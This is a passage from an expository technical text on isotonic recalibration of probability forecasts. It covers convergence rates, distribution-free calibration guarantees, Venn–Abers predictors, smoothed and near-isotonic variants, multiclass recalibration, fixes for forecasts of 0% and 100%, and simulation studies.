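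| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 15,625 | 25 |
| 1 point | 0.0001 | 125,000 | 50 |

Halving the gap multiplies the number of cases needed to break even by eight. For the isotonic fit, the large-sample distribution that Dimitriadis and colleagues use for their bands implies an error of about 0.19 × n^(−2/3) in this setting, instead of 0.25 × n^(−2/3), so the fit breaks even with roughly 30% fewer cases. These figures indicate only the order of magnitude, because overfitting at the two ends of the map increases the error in small samples and frequencies bunched near 0 or 1 reduce it.

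A parametric curve such as Platt scaling can do better, but only if the true curve has the assumed shape. Its squared error then falls as 1/n, because it has only two parameters to estimate. Sun and colleagues simulated a case where the assumed shape was right and one where it was wrong, and reported the error that each method stayed below in 90 of 100 calibration sets. When the true curve was S-shaped, this error was 0.00012 for Platt scaling and 0.00084 for equal-count binning. When it had a different shape, the error was 0.0037 for Platt scaling and 0.00080 for binning. More data wouldn't have helped Platt scaling much in the second case, because no choice of its two parameters fits the true curve.

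### Noisier data, fewer blocks

The isotonic fit chooses its own number of blocks, and Wüthrich and Ziegel prove that this number tends to fall as the data get noisier. They consider outcomes of the form

yᵢ = μᵢ + σεᵢ,

where the true means μᵢ increase with the score, the εᵢ are random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. Their theorem is that the expected number of blocks decreases as σ increases. If the noise can take any value, the decrease is strict.

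Dividing all the outcomes by σ doesn't change the blocks. The outcomes become μᵢ/σ + εᵢ, so lowering σ amounts to adding a rising trend to the same noise. A boundary between blocks falls at a given place when every run of cases ending there has a lower average than every run starting just after it. A rising trend adds more to the later runs than to the earlier ones, so lowering σ keeps every existing boundary and may create new ones.

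This is useful because noisy outcomes need more averaging. It also means that a fit with few blocks suggests the scores explain little of the variation in the outcomes. Wüthrich and Ziegel see an advantage for insurers, whose claims data are very noisy, because recalibration reduces a neural network's thousands of different prices to a few groups that people can inspect. The theorem doesn't cover 0-or-1 outcomes, because their noise can't be increased without changing the probabilities.

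### A guarantee for any distribution

All the error rates above assume that the true curve never decreases, and you can't be sure of that. Without this assumption, researchers have tried to prove only that the recalibrated values will be nearly calibrated on new cases, whether or not they are accurate.

A finite sample cannot guarantee exact calibration on new cases. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel point out that even if every case gets the same forecast, exact calibration requires knowing the true overall frequency, which a finite sample can only estimate. At best, the calibration error shrinks as the calibration set grows.

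Rossellini and colleagues proved in 2026 that, with 0-or-1 outcomes, the isotonic fit's ECE on new cases tends to zero as the fitting sample grows, whatever the distribution of scores and outcomes. This had been an open question. The ECE here is the true average gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcome rates, without bins or sampling error.

The number of blocks is limited because blocks of each size can have only so many different averages. To get as many blocks as possible out of n cases, you would use the averages that need the fewest cases first, but these soon run out.

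| Block size | New averages available | Total blocks | Total cases used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/3, 2/3 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 1/4, 3/4 | 7 | 18 |
| 5 | 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 | 11 | 38 |
| 6 | 1/6, 5/6 | 13 | 50 |
| 7 | 1/7, 2/7, …, 6/7 | 19 | 92 |

Eight more cases make one more block, so 100 cases can produce at most 20 blocks. In general, there are about 0.30K² fractions from 0 to 1 with denominators up to K, and using each as the mean of one block takes about 0.20K³ cases. The maximum for n cases is therefore about 0.88 × n^(2/3) blocks. For every n, some sequence of outcomes reaches the exact limit that this formula approximates. With 18 cases, for example, the outcomes 0, 1000, 100, 10, 110, 1110, 1 give seven blocks, separated here by commas.

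The ECE on new cases is the sum, over all blocks, of the share of new cases that fall in the block times the gap between the block's average outcome in the calibration set and its true frequency. Ordinary sampling theory would bound each gap if the blocks were fixed in advance, but PAV uses the outcomes to choose them and tends to choose runs whose averages are unusual. Rossellini and colleagues therefore bound the sampling error for every interval of scores at the same time. About n²/2 intervals matter, but covering them all increases the bound only by a factor that grows with log n.

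**Adding up.** With k blocks, the total is largest when each holds an equal share of the cases, and it is then of order √(k log n / n). Putting in the maximum k gives

ECE on new cases = at most a constant × n^(−1/6) × √(log n), with high probability.

This tends to zero because the number of blocks grows more slowly than the number of cases. If the outcome could take any value, as a claim size can, n cases could form n blocks, and the proof would fail at its first step.

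The proof also contains an explicit bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ECE ≤ 2√(12kL/n) + 4k(L/3 + 2)/n, where L = ln(2en/δ).

With δ = 0.05 and the largest possible k, the bound is 9.1 for n = 1,000 and 3.1 for n = 1,000,000 (about 8,800 blocks). An ECE can't be larger than 1, so neither bound is informative. The bound drops below 1 only at about 1.6 billion cases.

Real fits usually have far fewer blocks than the maximum, and you can put the actual number into the formula. A fit with 100 blocks on a million cases has a bound of 0.30, which is informative but far from useful. Rossellini and colleagues say that the result is loose. Their simulations suggest that the number of blocks grows only as n^(1/3) when the true curve rises, and they expect the ECE to fall as n^(−1/3) in that case. So the theorem is reassuring about what happens as the calibration set grows, but you can't use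 it to judge whether a particular set is large enough.

The theorem requires that the cases be independent draws from one population and that each new score get the value of one of the fitted blocks. It therefore doesn't cover the values that scikit-learn interpolates between blocks.

### Why Platt scaling has no such guarantee

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* that no method that maps different scores to different probabilities can have this kind of guarantee. Platt scaling, temperature scaling and other methods that fit a smooth, strictly increasing curve therefore can't have one.

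Two imaginary worlds show the difficulty. In the first, every case has a 50% chance of being positive, whatever its score. In the second, a coin tossed in advance for each possible score decides whether all cases with that score are positive or all are negative. If no two cases ever share a score, the data from the two worlds look exactly the same, and a good Platt curve would be almost flat at 50% in both. The curve is calibrated in the first world, but in the second every forecast is off by about 50 points. This is because the curve's values still differ slightly from score to score, so each forecast belongs to a single score, whose true frequency of positives is 0 or 1.

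An isotonic map or a set of bins would also give forecasts near 50% in the second world, but it would give the same value to many scores. Half of the cases with that value would be positive, so the forecasts would be calibrated but useless for telling the cases apart.

The published proof uses a different argument and shows that if the guarantee must hold with probability 90% for every distribution, the permitted gap can never fall below 0.2, however large the calibration set. This worst-case result doesn't mean that Platt scaling is badly calibrated in practice, where true curves rarely look like the one in the second world.

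For bins that you fix before seeing the outcomes, Gupta and colleagues give a bound that is useful at ordinary sample sizes. With N cases in the smallest bin, B bins and outcome variance V in that bin, all the gaps are at most

√(2V ln(3B/α)/N) + 3 ln(3B/α)/N

with probability at least 1 − α. For ten bins of 1,000 cases each, α = 0.1 and the largest possible variance, 0.25, this is 7 percentage points. With 100,000 cases in each bin it is about half a point. The isotonic bound for the same million cases was above 1. Much of the difference is the price of letting the outcomes choose the blocks and of allowing for the largest possible number of them.

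### A faster rate for well-behaved curves

The second imaginary world is strange because its true curve jumps between 0 and 1 infinitely often. van der Laan and colleagues exclude such curves by assuming bounded variation, meaning that the curve's rises and falls add up to a finite total. The curve doesn't have to be non-decreasing. For example, one that climbs from 20% to 60% and then drops to 40% has a total variation of 0.6. Under this assumption, the squared calibration error of the isotonic fit falls as n^(−2/3), so the typical gap falls as n^(−1/3). Halving that gap takes eight times as many cases, compared with more than 64 times as many at the rate that holds for every distribution.

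The proof is for predicted treatment effects, which are harder to calibrate than ordinary probabilities because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. The isotonic fit therefore uses a substitute outcome for each patient, calculated from the patient's actual result, an estimated probability of having received the treatment, and estimated results with and without it. Errors in these estimates add a second term to the calibration error. This term depends on the product of the error in the treatment probabilities and the error in the estimated results, so it is small if either is estimated well. It disappears in a randomised trial, where the treatment probabilities are known. The outcomes must be bounded but don't have to be 0 or 1. Like the rate for every distribution, this rate includes an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate the error for a given n.

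### Adding a band around the prediction

The ECE is sensitive to small changes in the isotonic map. Adding the tiny upward slope that preserves the model's ranking barely changes the predictions, but it makes the map one-to-one, so the impossibility result applies. A guarantee that such a small change can remove seems too strict, which is a reason to ask instead whether a prediction is close to some calibrated prediction.

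Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, use the automatic calibration on the fitting data to prove a guarantee for new cases. Their procedure adds the new case to the calibration set with each outcome it could have, and refits the method each time. One of these refits uses the outcome that will really happen, and it is automatically calibrated on its own n + 1 cases. If all orders of the cases are equally likely (exchangeability), the new case is no different from the others, so this refit's prediction for it is calibrated too. We don't know which refit this is, so the procedure reports the range from the lowest prediction to the highest, which always contains a calibrated one.

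Suppose the new case falls in a bin with 99 calibration cases, 30 of them positive. With the new case included, the bin's average will be 30/100 or 31/100, depending on the new outcome, so the band runs from 30% to 31%. Venn–Abers predictors, described in the next section, apply the same idea to isotonic fits with 0-or-1 outcomes.

The isotonic version holds even if the true curve isn't isotonic, and it extends to forecasts of whole distributions, such as tomorrow's temperature. But the band is helpful only if it is narrow. Ziegel's lecture *Calibration of probabilistic predictions* (2026) gives an upper limit of 14 × n^(−1/6) for the expected width of the isotonic band. The limit is 4.4 for 1,000 cases and 1.4 for a million, and it falls below 1 only after 7.5 million. As with the ECE bound, the actual bands are much narrower than the limit. Their width varies with the score, and Allen and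 colleagues use it to measure how little data there is near the new case. Rossellini and colleagues point out that the result bounds the distance to a calibrated prediction, which is a weaker property than a small ECE.

### When the ranking is wrong

The calibration guarantees hold even when the model ranks cases incorrectly, but they don't ensure accurate predictions. For the bank's fraud model, the isotonic map returned 20%, 50% and 50% at scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, where the true fraud rates were 20%, 60% and 40%. The map is perfectly calibrated, because half of all payments with a value of 50% are fraudulent, but its mean squared error against the true rates stays at 0.0067.

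But the raw scores had a mean squared error of 0.087, so the recalibrated values are far better. In general, the best non-decreasing map can't be worse than leaving the scores unchanged, and van der Laan and colleagues prove that the fitted map approaches the best one, under the same assumption of bounded variation. Recalibration can therefore raise the root mean squared error only by an amount that falls as n^(−1/3). For a model that was already good, this amount may be larger than any gain.

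| Property | Does it need a correct ranking? |
|---|---|
| The ECE on new cases tends to zero | No |
| In the long run, the map is no less accurate than the raw scores | No |
| The map approaches the true frequency at each score | Yes, of the scores' true frequencies |
| The map approaches the true probability of each case | Yes, of the individual cases |

The last row is the most demanding. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel prove that isotonic recalibration can recover each case's true average outcome, assuming the model ranks individual cases in the right order. Ben's forecasts don't meet this assumption, because he gives 60% both to days with a 90% chance of rain and to days with a 30% chance.

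### When the population changes

Every guarantee so far assumes that new cases come from the same population as the calibration set. Suppose that 20 of Ben's 40 wetter days this year have a 90% chance of rain and the other 20 have a 30% chance. A map fitted to this year's weather will return 60% for these days. Next year, the chance of rain on each kind of day stays the same, but only 10 of the 40 days are the 90% kind and 30 are the 30% kind. It will then rain on about 18 of them, or 45%, but the map will still return 60%.

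Statisticians call this covariate shift. If you know how the mix changed, you can correct for it by giving each calibration case a weight equal to its kind's new share divided by its old share. Here the weights are 0.5 for the first kind of day and 1.5 for the second, and the weighted frequency is 45%. Gupta and colleagues prove that binning with such weights remains calibrated for any distribution if the weights are known and bounded. Their error bound grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, so a ratio of 3 makes it nine times as large. If you don't know the weights, you need to estimate them reliably from unlabelled cases in the new population. Ben can't do this without a barometer, because he can't tell the two kinds of day apart.

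A second kind of change, called label shift, is easier to handle. Only the share of positive cases changes, as when a disease becomes rarer while its symptoms stay the same. Reweighting the two classes before the fit corrects for this, but you can also adjust a finished map. If z is a calibrated probability for the old population, the right value for the new one is

w₁z / (w₁z + w₀(1 − z)),

where w₁ is the new share of positive cases divided by the old share, and w₀ is the same ratio for negative cases. If the share falls from 50% to 10%, a probability of 90% becomes 50%. The formula never changes the order of the cases.

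Sun and colleagues recommend fitting the recalibration map on the plentiful old data and using the new labelled data only to estimate the new share of positive cases. They simulated a fall in that share from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 old cases and 100 new ones, and averaged the results of ten runs.

| Method | Error of the curve | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Old recalibration map, unchanged | 0.019 | 0.029 |
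| New map fitted to the 100 new cases | 0.051 | 0.060 |
| Adjustment for the new share, no recalibration | 0.026 | 0.035 |
| Old map plus adjustment for the new share | 0.0034 | 0.013 |

The map fitted only to the new cases did worst, because 100 cases, about ten of them positive, are enough for only a few coarse bins. The two-stage method does well because it estimates only one number from the new data. With n new cases, its error falls as 1/n, compared with n^(−2/3) for a map fitted to them from scratch. The theorem covers binning, but the adjustment can be applied to the output of any recalibration method.

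Neither correction helps if the relationship between the cases and their outcomes changes, for example because fraudsters change their methods. The old outcomes then no longer reflect the new frequencies, so you need new labelled cases. In May 2026, Ziegel described extending the conformal argument to changing populations as work in progress.

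## Modified versions that limit overfitting

Most modified versions of isotonic recalibration fix either the forecasts of 0% and 100% at the ends of the map or the ties that its flat steps create, but not both. In the ten-case example, the ordinary map has both problems. It gives 0 to the two lowest scores, 1/3 to the next three, 1/2 to the next two and 1 to the top three.

### Venn–Abers predictors

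Suppose a new case scores 0.90. Its neighbours, cases 9 and 10, were both positive, so the ordinary map gives it 100%. A Venn–Abers predictor adds the new case to the calibration set and fits the map twice, once for each outcome it could have:

- With outcome 0, the outcomes at the top of the scale are 1, 1, 0, 1. The new case joins cases 8 and 9 in a block with the value 2/3.
- With outcome 1, nothing is out of order and the new case gets the value 1.

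The prediction is the pair (2/3, 1). Vovk and Petej (2012) introduced the method in *Venn-Abers Predictors*. "Venn" is the name of a wider family of predictors, and "Abers" comes from the initials of the five people who published the PAV algorithm in 1955.

If you need a single probability, you can choose the one that limits your regret, meaning your extra loss compared with the member of the pair that matches the real outcome. For log loss, the regret from forecasting p is ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)) if the outcome is 0 and ln(p₁/p) if it is 1. The worst case is mildest when the two are equal, which gives

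p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

For the new case, p = 1/(1/3 + 1) = 75%, and the regret is ln(4/3) = 0.29 whichever outcome occurs. The same argument for the Brier score gives p = p₁ + p₀²/2 − p₁²/2, or 72%. Both formulas move the forecast towards 50%, and they move it further when p₀ and p₁ are far apart.

The merged forecast can never be 0 or 1. With five positive and five negative calibration cases, it must lie between 1/7 and 6/7, the same limits that Platt's adjusted outcomes impose. These limits move towards 0 and 1 as the calibration set grows. They protect the log loss more than the Brier score. If the true chance at a score of 0.90 is 90%, a forecast of 100% has a better expected Brier score than one of 75% because it is closer to 90%, but its expected log loss is infinite, compared with 0.40 for the 75% forecast.

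**What the guarantee covers.** As with the bands in the previous section, one member of the pair is perfectly calibrated if the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from one population. It is the member that corresponds to the real outcome, so you can't identify it in advance. The guarantee is useful only when the pair is narrow, because a predictor that always returned (0, 1) would also meet it. The guarantee also holds on average over calibration sets, not for your particular one.

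The guarantee doesn't cover the merged probability. Vovk and Petej merged the pairs only to compare their method with others, and they advise keeping the pair because its width shows how uncertain the forecast is. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the pair widens where the isotonic fit overfits. In the example, the pair is 33 percentage points wide at 0.90, compared with one point for the bin of 99 cases in the previous section.

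The guarantee also depends on keeping the training and calibration cases apart. The original method retrains the model for each new case and each possible outcome, so 10,000 new cases need 20,000 rounds of training. Vovk and Petej also tried a simplified version that trains the model once and fits both maps to the training cases, and they showed how it can fail. In their example, half the cases have a positive input, and two thirds of those have outcome 1, compared with one third of the rest. The model memorises its training cases, scoring them 1 if their input is positive and 0 otherwise, and gives any case it hasn't seen a score of 2. Every new case therefore scores above the whole calibration set and gets a pair of about (2/3, 1), although only half of new cases have outcome 1.

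Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, reduced the method's computing time by training the model once and calibrating it on separate cases. The pair depends only on where the new score falls among the calibration scores. With ten different scores there are 21 possible positions (ten ties and eleven gaps), so a program can work out every pair in advance. Moving the added case past one neighbour changes a single point on the graph of running totals, and building the whole table takes time proportional to k for k sorted calibration scores. Each new case then needs only a lookup, in time proportional to log k. In the large benchmark *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, however, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) measured an average rise of 139.5% in processor time at prediction.

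Vovk and colleagues also proposed a cross-validated version. It splits the data into, say, five folds, trains five models, calibrates each on the fold left out of its training, and merges the five pairs of probabilities using geometric means. The guarantee hasn't been proved for this version. They tested both versions on Adult, a data set of census records, using the first 5,000 cases for training and calibration and the other 43,842 for testing. These are the averages over six kinds of model, converted to the scales used so far.

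| Method | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.112 | 0.361 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.110 | infinite |
| Venn–Abers, 1,000 calibration cases | 0.108 | 0.343 |
| Cross-validated Venn–Abers | 0.106 | 0.337 |

Isotonic regression had infinite log loss for all six models. Fitting the map twice, as Venn–Abers does, improved the Brier score by about 0.001, and cross-validation improved it by another 0.002, so most of the improvement came from using the data better. With the full training set of 32,561 cases, the isotonic and Venn–Abers versions had almost the same Brier scores.

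The gain is larger when data are scarce. On nine very small data sets with six classifiers each, the simplified version had a lower squared error than isotonic regression in 52 of 54 comparisons. But both methods reused the training cases in those tests, which hurts isotonic regression more. Venn–Abers also did not significantly improve bagged trees, which were already well calibrated.

When the outcome is an amount with known limits rather than yes or no, you can refit with the lowest and the highest possible value and report the range. For an amount without limits, such as an insurance claim, *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) adds conformal prediction, which gives a range that contains the outcome with a chosen probability. The paper reports somewhat better predictions than standard regression methods on larger training sets. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel use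 a similar construction to get an interval that contains a calibrated prediction with, say, 90% probability, and prove that under some assumptions the interval's width shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows.

### Near-isotonic ensembles

Venn–Abers predictors keep the rule that a higher score never gets a lower value. For the bank's fraud model, whose true fraud rates at three scores were 20%, 60% and 40%, they would still give nearly the same forecast to the upper two groups. *Binary Classifier Calibration using an Ensemble of Near Isotonic Regression Models* (2015) relaxes the rule by putting a price on breaking it. The fit minimises

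½ × sum of (yᵢ − gᵢ)² + λ × sum of max(gᵢ − gᵢ₊₁, 0).

With λ = 0 the fit copies the outcomes, and with a large enough λ it is the ordinary isotonic map. As λ rises, fitted values that are out of order move towards each other until they merge, and they never separate. A modified PAV algorithm finds the whole sequence of maps in time proportional to n log n.

In the ten-case example, as λ increases from 0, case 3 falls from 1 to 1 − λ, while cases 4 and 5 rise together from 0 to λ/2. Cases 6 and 7 meet at 1/2 when λ = 1/2. At that λ, case 3 has the value 0.5 and cases 4 and 5 have 0.25, so the map still decreases in one place. Cases 3, 4 and 5 meet at 1/3 when λ = 2/3.

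The method averages the maps at the merging points, leaving out λ = 0, instead of choosing one λ. It weights them by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra blocks. The λ penalty moves a block's value by at most λ divided by the block's size for each neighbouring block, so it barely changes large blocks. With 100 payments at each score, the fraud rates of 60% and 40% merge at λ = 10, but with a million at each score they merge only at λ = 100,000. The ensemble can therefore learn a real fall in the fraud rate from enough data.

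On simulated data with a pattern that a straight line can't separate, a linear support vector machine had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.52 on 1,000 test cases. Isotonic regression raised it to 0.65 and the ensemble to 0.85. Their Brier scores were 0.21 and 0.14, against 0.27 for the raw model. The ECE of the isotonic map was 0.35, worse than the raw model's 0.28, which is odd because an isotonic map should be nearly calibrated even when the ranking is wrong. When the support vector machine could draw a curved boundary and ranked the cases almost perfectly, isotonic regression and the ensemble did equally well.

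On 40 real data sets, the ensemble had the best average rank for squared error with all three classifiers tested. Its lead over isotonic regression was statistically significant for logistic regression and naive Bayes but not for support vector machines. Ranks don't measure the size of a gain, and every method was calibrated on the training data. The evaluation also left out log loss, which can be infinite for the ensemble because it can still predict exactly 0 or 1. In the ten-case example, none of the order violations involve the end blocks, so every map in the average still starts at 0 and ends at 1.

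### Smooth isotonic regression

Smoothing removes the steps in the isotonic fit. Jiang and colleagues, who proposed it in 2011, take one point from each isotonic block and join the points with a cubic curve that never decreases. Resin uses a simpler version with straight lines, which connect points placed at each block's median score and average outcome and extend to (0, 0) and (1, 1).

For the ten cases, the points are (0.10, 0), (0.35, 1/3), (0.60, 1/2) and (0.85, 1). Cases 3, 4 and 5, which all had 33%, now get 20%, 33% and 40%. If the raw scores are the true probabilities, these values are closer overall to the true 25%, 35% and 45%, and the mean squared distance from the true probabilities over all ten cases falls from 0.016 to 0.005.

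Smoothing doesn't fix the ends of the map. The line is flat at 100% between 0.85 and 1, so the new case scored 0.90 still gets 100%. Smoothing also loses the exact match with the calibration set, since the ten forecasts now add up to 4.87 instead of 5. A map that rises everywhere, like Platt scaling's, can't have a calibration guarantee that holds for every distribution.

Resin tested the method on the image classifiers that had done badly with histogram binning. Resin fitted a separate map for each category of image, then either left the resulting probabilities unchanged or rescaled them to add up to 1. The figures are averages over seven classifiers on CIFAR-10, multiplied by 100.

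| Method | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.063 | 8.282 | 0.781 |
| Isotonic | 0.027 | 8.248 | 0.779 |
| Isotonic, rescaled | 0.047 | 8.277 | 0.770 |
| Smoothed isotonic | 0.051 | 8.282 | 0.769 |
| Smoothed isotonic, rescaled | 0.047 | 8.283 | 0.764 |

The plain isotonic maps removed more than half of the miscalibration but lost nearly as much in discrimination. Smoothing restored the discrimination but lost much of the calibration gain, for a slightly better overall score. On CIFAR-100, the plain maps worsened the Brier score from 0.327 for the raw models to 0.333, while the smoothed and rescaled maps improved it to 0.320. These gains are only about 2%, but the classifiers were already good.

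A smooth curve can also be more practical. *Development and validation of predictive models for unplanned hospitalization*, a study of patients in the Basque Country, used a monotone cubic curve after isotonic regression because the steps gave so many patients the same predicted risk that they could not be sorted by it.

### Several classes

For models with three or more classes, the usual approach is to fit one isotonic map per class and then divide each case's values by their total so that they add up to 1. Zadrozny and Elkan proposed this in 2002. Each map is calibrated on its own, but the division can undo this calibration.

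Suppose the map for class A returns 60% for a group of cases, and 60% of them do belong to A. For half of these cases the other classes' maps return values that add up to 60%, and for the other half 20%. Rescaling divides by the totals, 1.2 and 0.8, which changes the forecast for A to 50% in the first half and 75% in the second. If A is equally common in both halves, these forecasts are wrong by 10 and 15 percentage points. In Resin's table, rescaling raised the miscalibration of the plain isotonic maps from 0.027 to 0.047. It still improved the Brier score, because the totals differ from case to case and so separate cases that the maps had tied. Fitting classes separately can also change which class gets the highest probability, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.1% to 95.0%.

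Berta and colleagues avoid the division by recalibrating all the classes together. With three classes, you can picture each forecast as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty in one class. Their method works as follows:

1. Start with the whole triangle as one region, whose forecast is the share of each class in the calibration set.
2. Choose a point and split the region around it into three parts, one for each class. A case goes to the class whose probability exceeds the point's by the most.
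3. Give each part the class shares of its own cases.
4. Keep the split only if it respects the model's ordering, meaning that any way of sorting the new forecasts into classes with a threshold was also possible with the raw ones.
5. Repeat with the region where a split makes the largest difference, and stop when no allowed split remains.

Class shares always add up to 1, so they need no rescaling and the method stays calibrated on the fitting data. With two classes, it gives the ordinary isotonic map. As in the two-class case, the order condition limits how finely the method can divide the data.

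They tested it on a logistic regression model for the three and four largest classes of the Covertype forest data. As in their two-class test, the order condition stopped the splitting before the map overfitted. With three or more classes, however, the recalibrated forecasts can lose some of the model's discrimination, which never happens on the fitting data with two classes. No split could meet the full order condition, so the program checks it only at the points where it splits. They tested only small numbers of classes, and think calibrating every class at once is too demanding beyond about five.

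Arad and Rosset's methods keep one-dimensional maps but build the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 into the optimisation. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) describe these methods in a review of isotonic variants in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*.

### Simple repairs

You can fix most of the trouble at the ends without a new algorithm.

One way to limit overfitting is to merge the end blocks with their neighbours, as Wüthrich and Ziegel do with their motorcycle claims. In the ten-case map, joining the top two blocks gives four positives out of five, or 80%, and joining the bottom two gives 20%. Calibration on the fitting data stays exact because every block is still the average of its own outcomes. However, the map discriminates less between cases, since the ten cases now have only two different forecasts, and the mean squared distance from the true probabilities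 rises from 0.016 to 0.023.

**Setting a minimum block size.** A minimum of five cases per block produces the same two-block map here. In larger data sets it removes small blocks anywhere on the scale, but it doesn't rule out forecasts of 0%. If the true chance is 1%, a block of 100 cases contains no positives 37% of the time. A more careful rule also accounts for uncertainty. Gharoun and colleagues describe a 2021 method, designed by Nyberg and Klami for data with few positives, that merges blocks until a Bayesian interval around each average is narrow enough.

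**Clipping** limits the range of the forecasts. This keeps the log loss finite, but the choice of limits matters. A wrong forecast of 99.9% adds 50% more log loss than a wrong forecast of 99%. If the event is rare, a floor of 1% may be far too high. For example, if one in a thousand of a bank's safest payments is fraudulent, that floor would overstate their risk tenfold. The limits can also come from the data. *Predicting 5-Year Mortality After Prosthetic Joint Infection*, a study of 13,371 patients, kept its isotonic forecasts between the lowest and highest death rates observed in groups of patients with similar predictions.

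Berta and colleagues pull each block's average towards the middle with Laplace smoothing, which in its usual form adds one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each block. The top block of three positives becomes 4/5 and the bottom block of two negatives becomes 1/4. Small blocks move the most, which can break the order of the averages. A block with 98 positives out of 100 moves to 97%, while a block above it containing only one example, a positive, falls from 100% to 67%.

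**Adding imaginary cases at the ends.** A reviewer of the paper by Vovk and colleagues suggested adding two imaginary cases before the fit, a negative above every score and a positive below every score. Because PAV runs on the enlarged data, the fitted probabilities still never decrease as the score rises. In the example, the top block's probability becomes 3/4, and the five lowest cases all get 1/3.

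### What each version gives up

The next table shows the results of applying these methods to the ten cases, assuming the raw scores were the true probabilities. The distance is the mean squared difference between a method's outputs and those probabilities at the ten scores, and the log loss is the expected loss on new outcomes at the same scores. Leaving the scores alone would give a distance of 0 and a log loss of 0.50.

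| Version | Distance | Log loss | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary isotonic map | 0.016 | infinite | – |
| Venn–Abers, merged by the log-loss formula | 0.015 | 0.55 | A single map, and the guarantee once you merge |
| Near-isotonic ensemble | 0.016 to 0.025 | infinite | The model's order, simplicity |
| Smoothed with straight lines | 0.005 | infinite | Exact calibration on the fitting data |
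| End blocks merged | 0.023 | 0.57 | Flexibility at the ends |
| Clipped to 1%–99% | 0.015 | 0.64 | Exact calibration on the fitting data |
| Clipped to 10%–90% | 0.008 | 0.53 | The same, and any forecast beyond the limits |
| Laplace smoothing | 0.013 | 0.54 | Exact calibration, and sometimes the order |
| Two imaginary end cases | 0.021 | 0.56 | Exact calibration on the real cases |

Ten outcomes are too few to rank the methods. Clipping at 10% does well partly by luck, because the true chances of the two lowest cases average 10%. The near-isotonic ensemble can only do worse here, since the model's order was right. But the table does show that fixing the ends and fixing the steps reduce different parts of the error, so you can combine them. Smoothing the map and then clipping it to 10%–90% reduces the distance to 0.003 and the log loss to 0.51.

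## Simulations in which the true probabilities are known

Weather records show whether it rained on a given day, but not what the chance of rain was. With real data you can therefore compare predictions only with outcomes, which vary by chance. Suppose recalibration changes a forecast from 50% to 60%, and the true probability is 60%. The mean squared distance from the true probability falls by 0.01, but the Brier score would still get worse in about 13% of samples of 100 real cases.

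In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true probabilities and draws the outcomes from them, and so can directly measure how far each prediction is from its true probability. But the researcher also chooses how the scores relate to the true probabilities and how many calibration cases to use, and these choices can determine the result.

### Estimating the reliability curve

Dimitriadis and colleagues used simulations to test how well isotonic regression estimates a reliability curve. They drew forecasts from three distributions: one uniform, one leaning towards high values, and one with three quarters of the forecasts bunched near 0. In some runs the forecasts could take only 10 or 50 different values, and in others any value. They compared isotonic regression with methods that used 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins, or bins with equal numbers of cases, where the number of bins grew with the sample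 size n as n^(1/6), n^(1/3) or n^(1/2). They averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

The isotonic curve had the smallest mean squared error at every sample size. Its advantage was largest when the forecasts were unevenly spread and took many different values, as the outputs of machine learning models often do.

This table uses the approximations behind the earlier break-even figures. It gives the typical error in percentage points for evenly spread, calibrated forecasts.

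| Method | 1,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bins | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| 10 bins | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 50 bins | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| n^(1/3) bins | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| n^(1/2) bins | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Isotonic | 4.4 | 0.9 |

Ten bins are a good choice for 1,000 cases and a poor one for 100,000, and the reverse is true of 50 bins.

Isotonic regression did slightly worse than binning only when the true curve was nearly flat and there were very few bins. The coin-toss formula explains this. If there are 1,000 cases and each has a 50% chance, the isotonic fit has a mean squared error of 0.0019, about the same as seven or eight bins. The error is 0.00125 with five bins and 0.00025 with one. But so few bins do badly when the curve rises, and you don't know in advance whether it does.

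The study shows which method estimates the curve more accurately, at least when the true curve never falls. It doesn't show that recalibration improves forecasts, because the researchers simulated the outcomes using the raw forecasts as the true probabilities. Replacing those forecasts with any estimated curve would have made them worse. An isotonic map fitted to 1,000 cases would typically have moved them by 4.4 points.

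### Distorting the true probabilities on purpose

Testing recalibration requires scores that start out wrong. In *From Uncertainty to Precision*, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024) generated 200 samples of 2,000 cases and distorted the true probabilities in known ways. One distortion raised each probability to a power, so that 50% became 12.5% or 79%, depending on the power. The other multiplied the log-odds; tripling them turns 60% into 77%. They fitted each correction on 1,200 cases from each sample and tested it on the other 800.

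When the log-odds were tripled, all four methods tested reduced the mean squared distance from the true probabilities on the test cases. The methods were Platt scaling, isotonic regression, beta calibration (a curve with three parameters) and local regression, which averages the outcomes of cases with similar scores.

The size of the distortion made this result almost certain. Nearly all the true probabilities lay between 25% and 75%, and tripling the log-odds typically moved them by 16 percentage points, a miscalibration of about 0.024. An isotonic curve fitted to 1,200 such cases has an error of only about 0.002. A more informative experiment would have reduced the distortion gradually until recalibration stopped improving the predictions.

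The area under the ROC curve fell slightly on the test cases. Isotonic regression can lower it by creating ties, whereas Platt scaling can't as long as its curve rises, because it keeps the cases in the same order.

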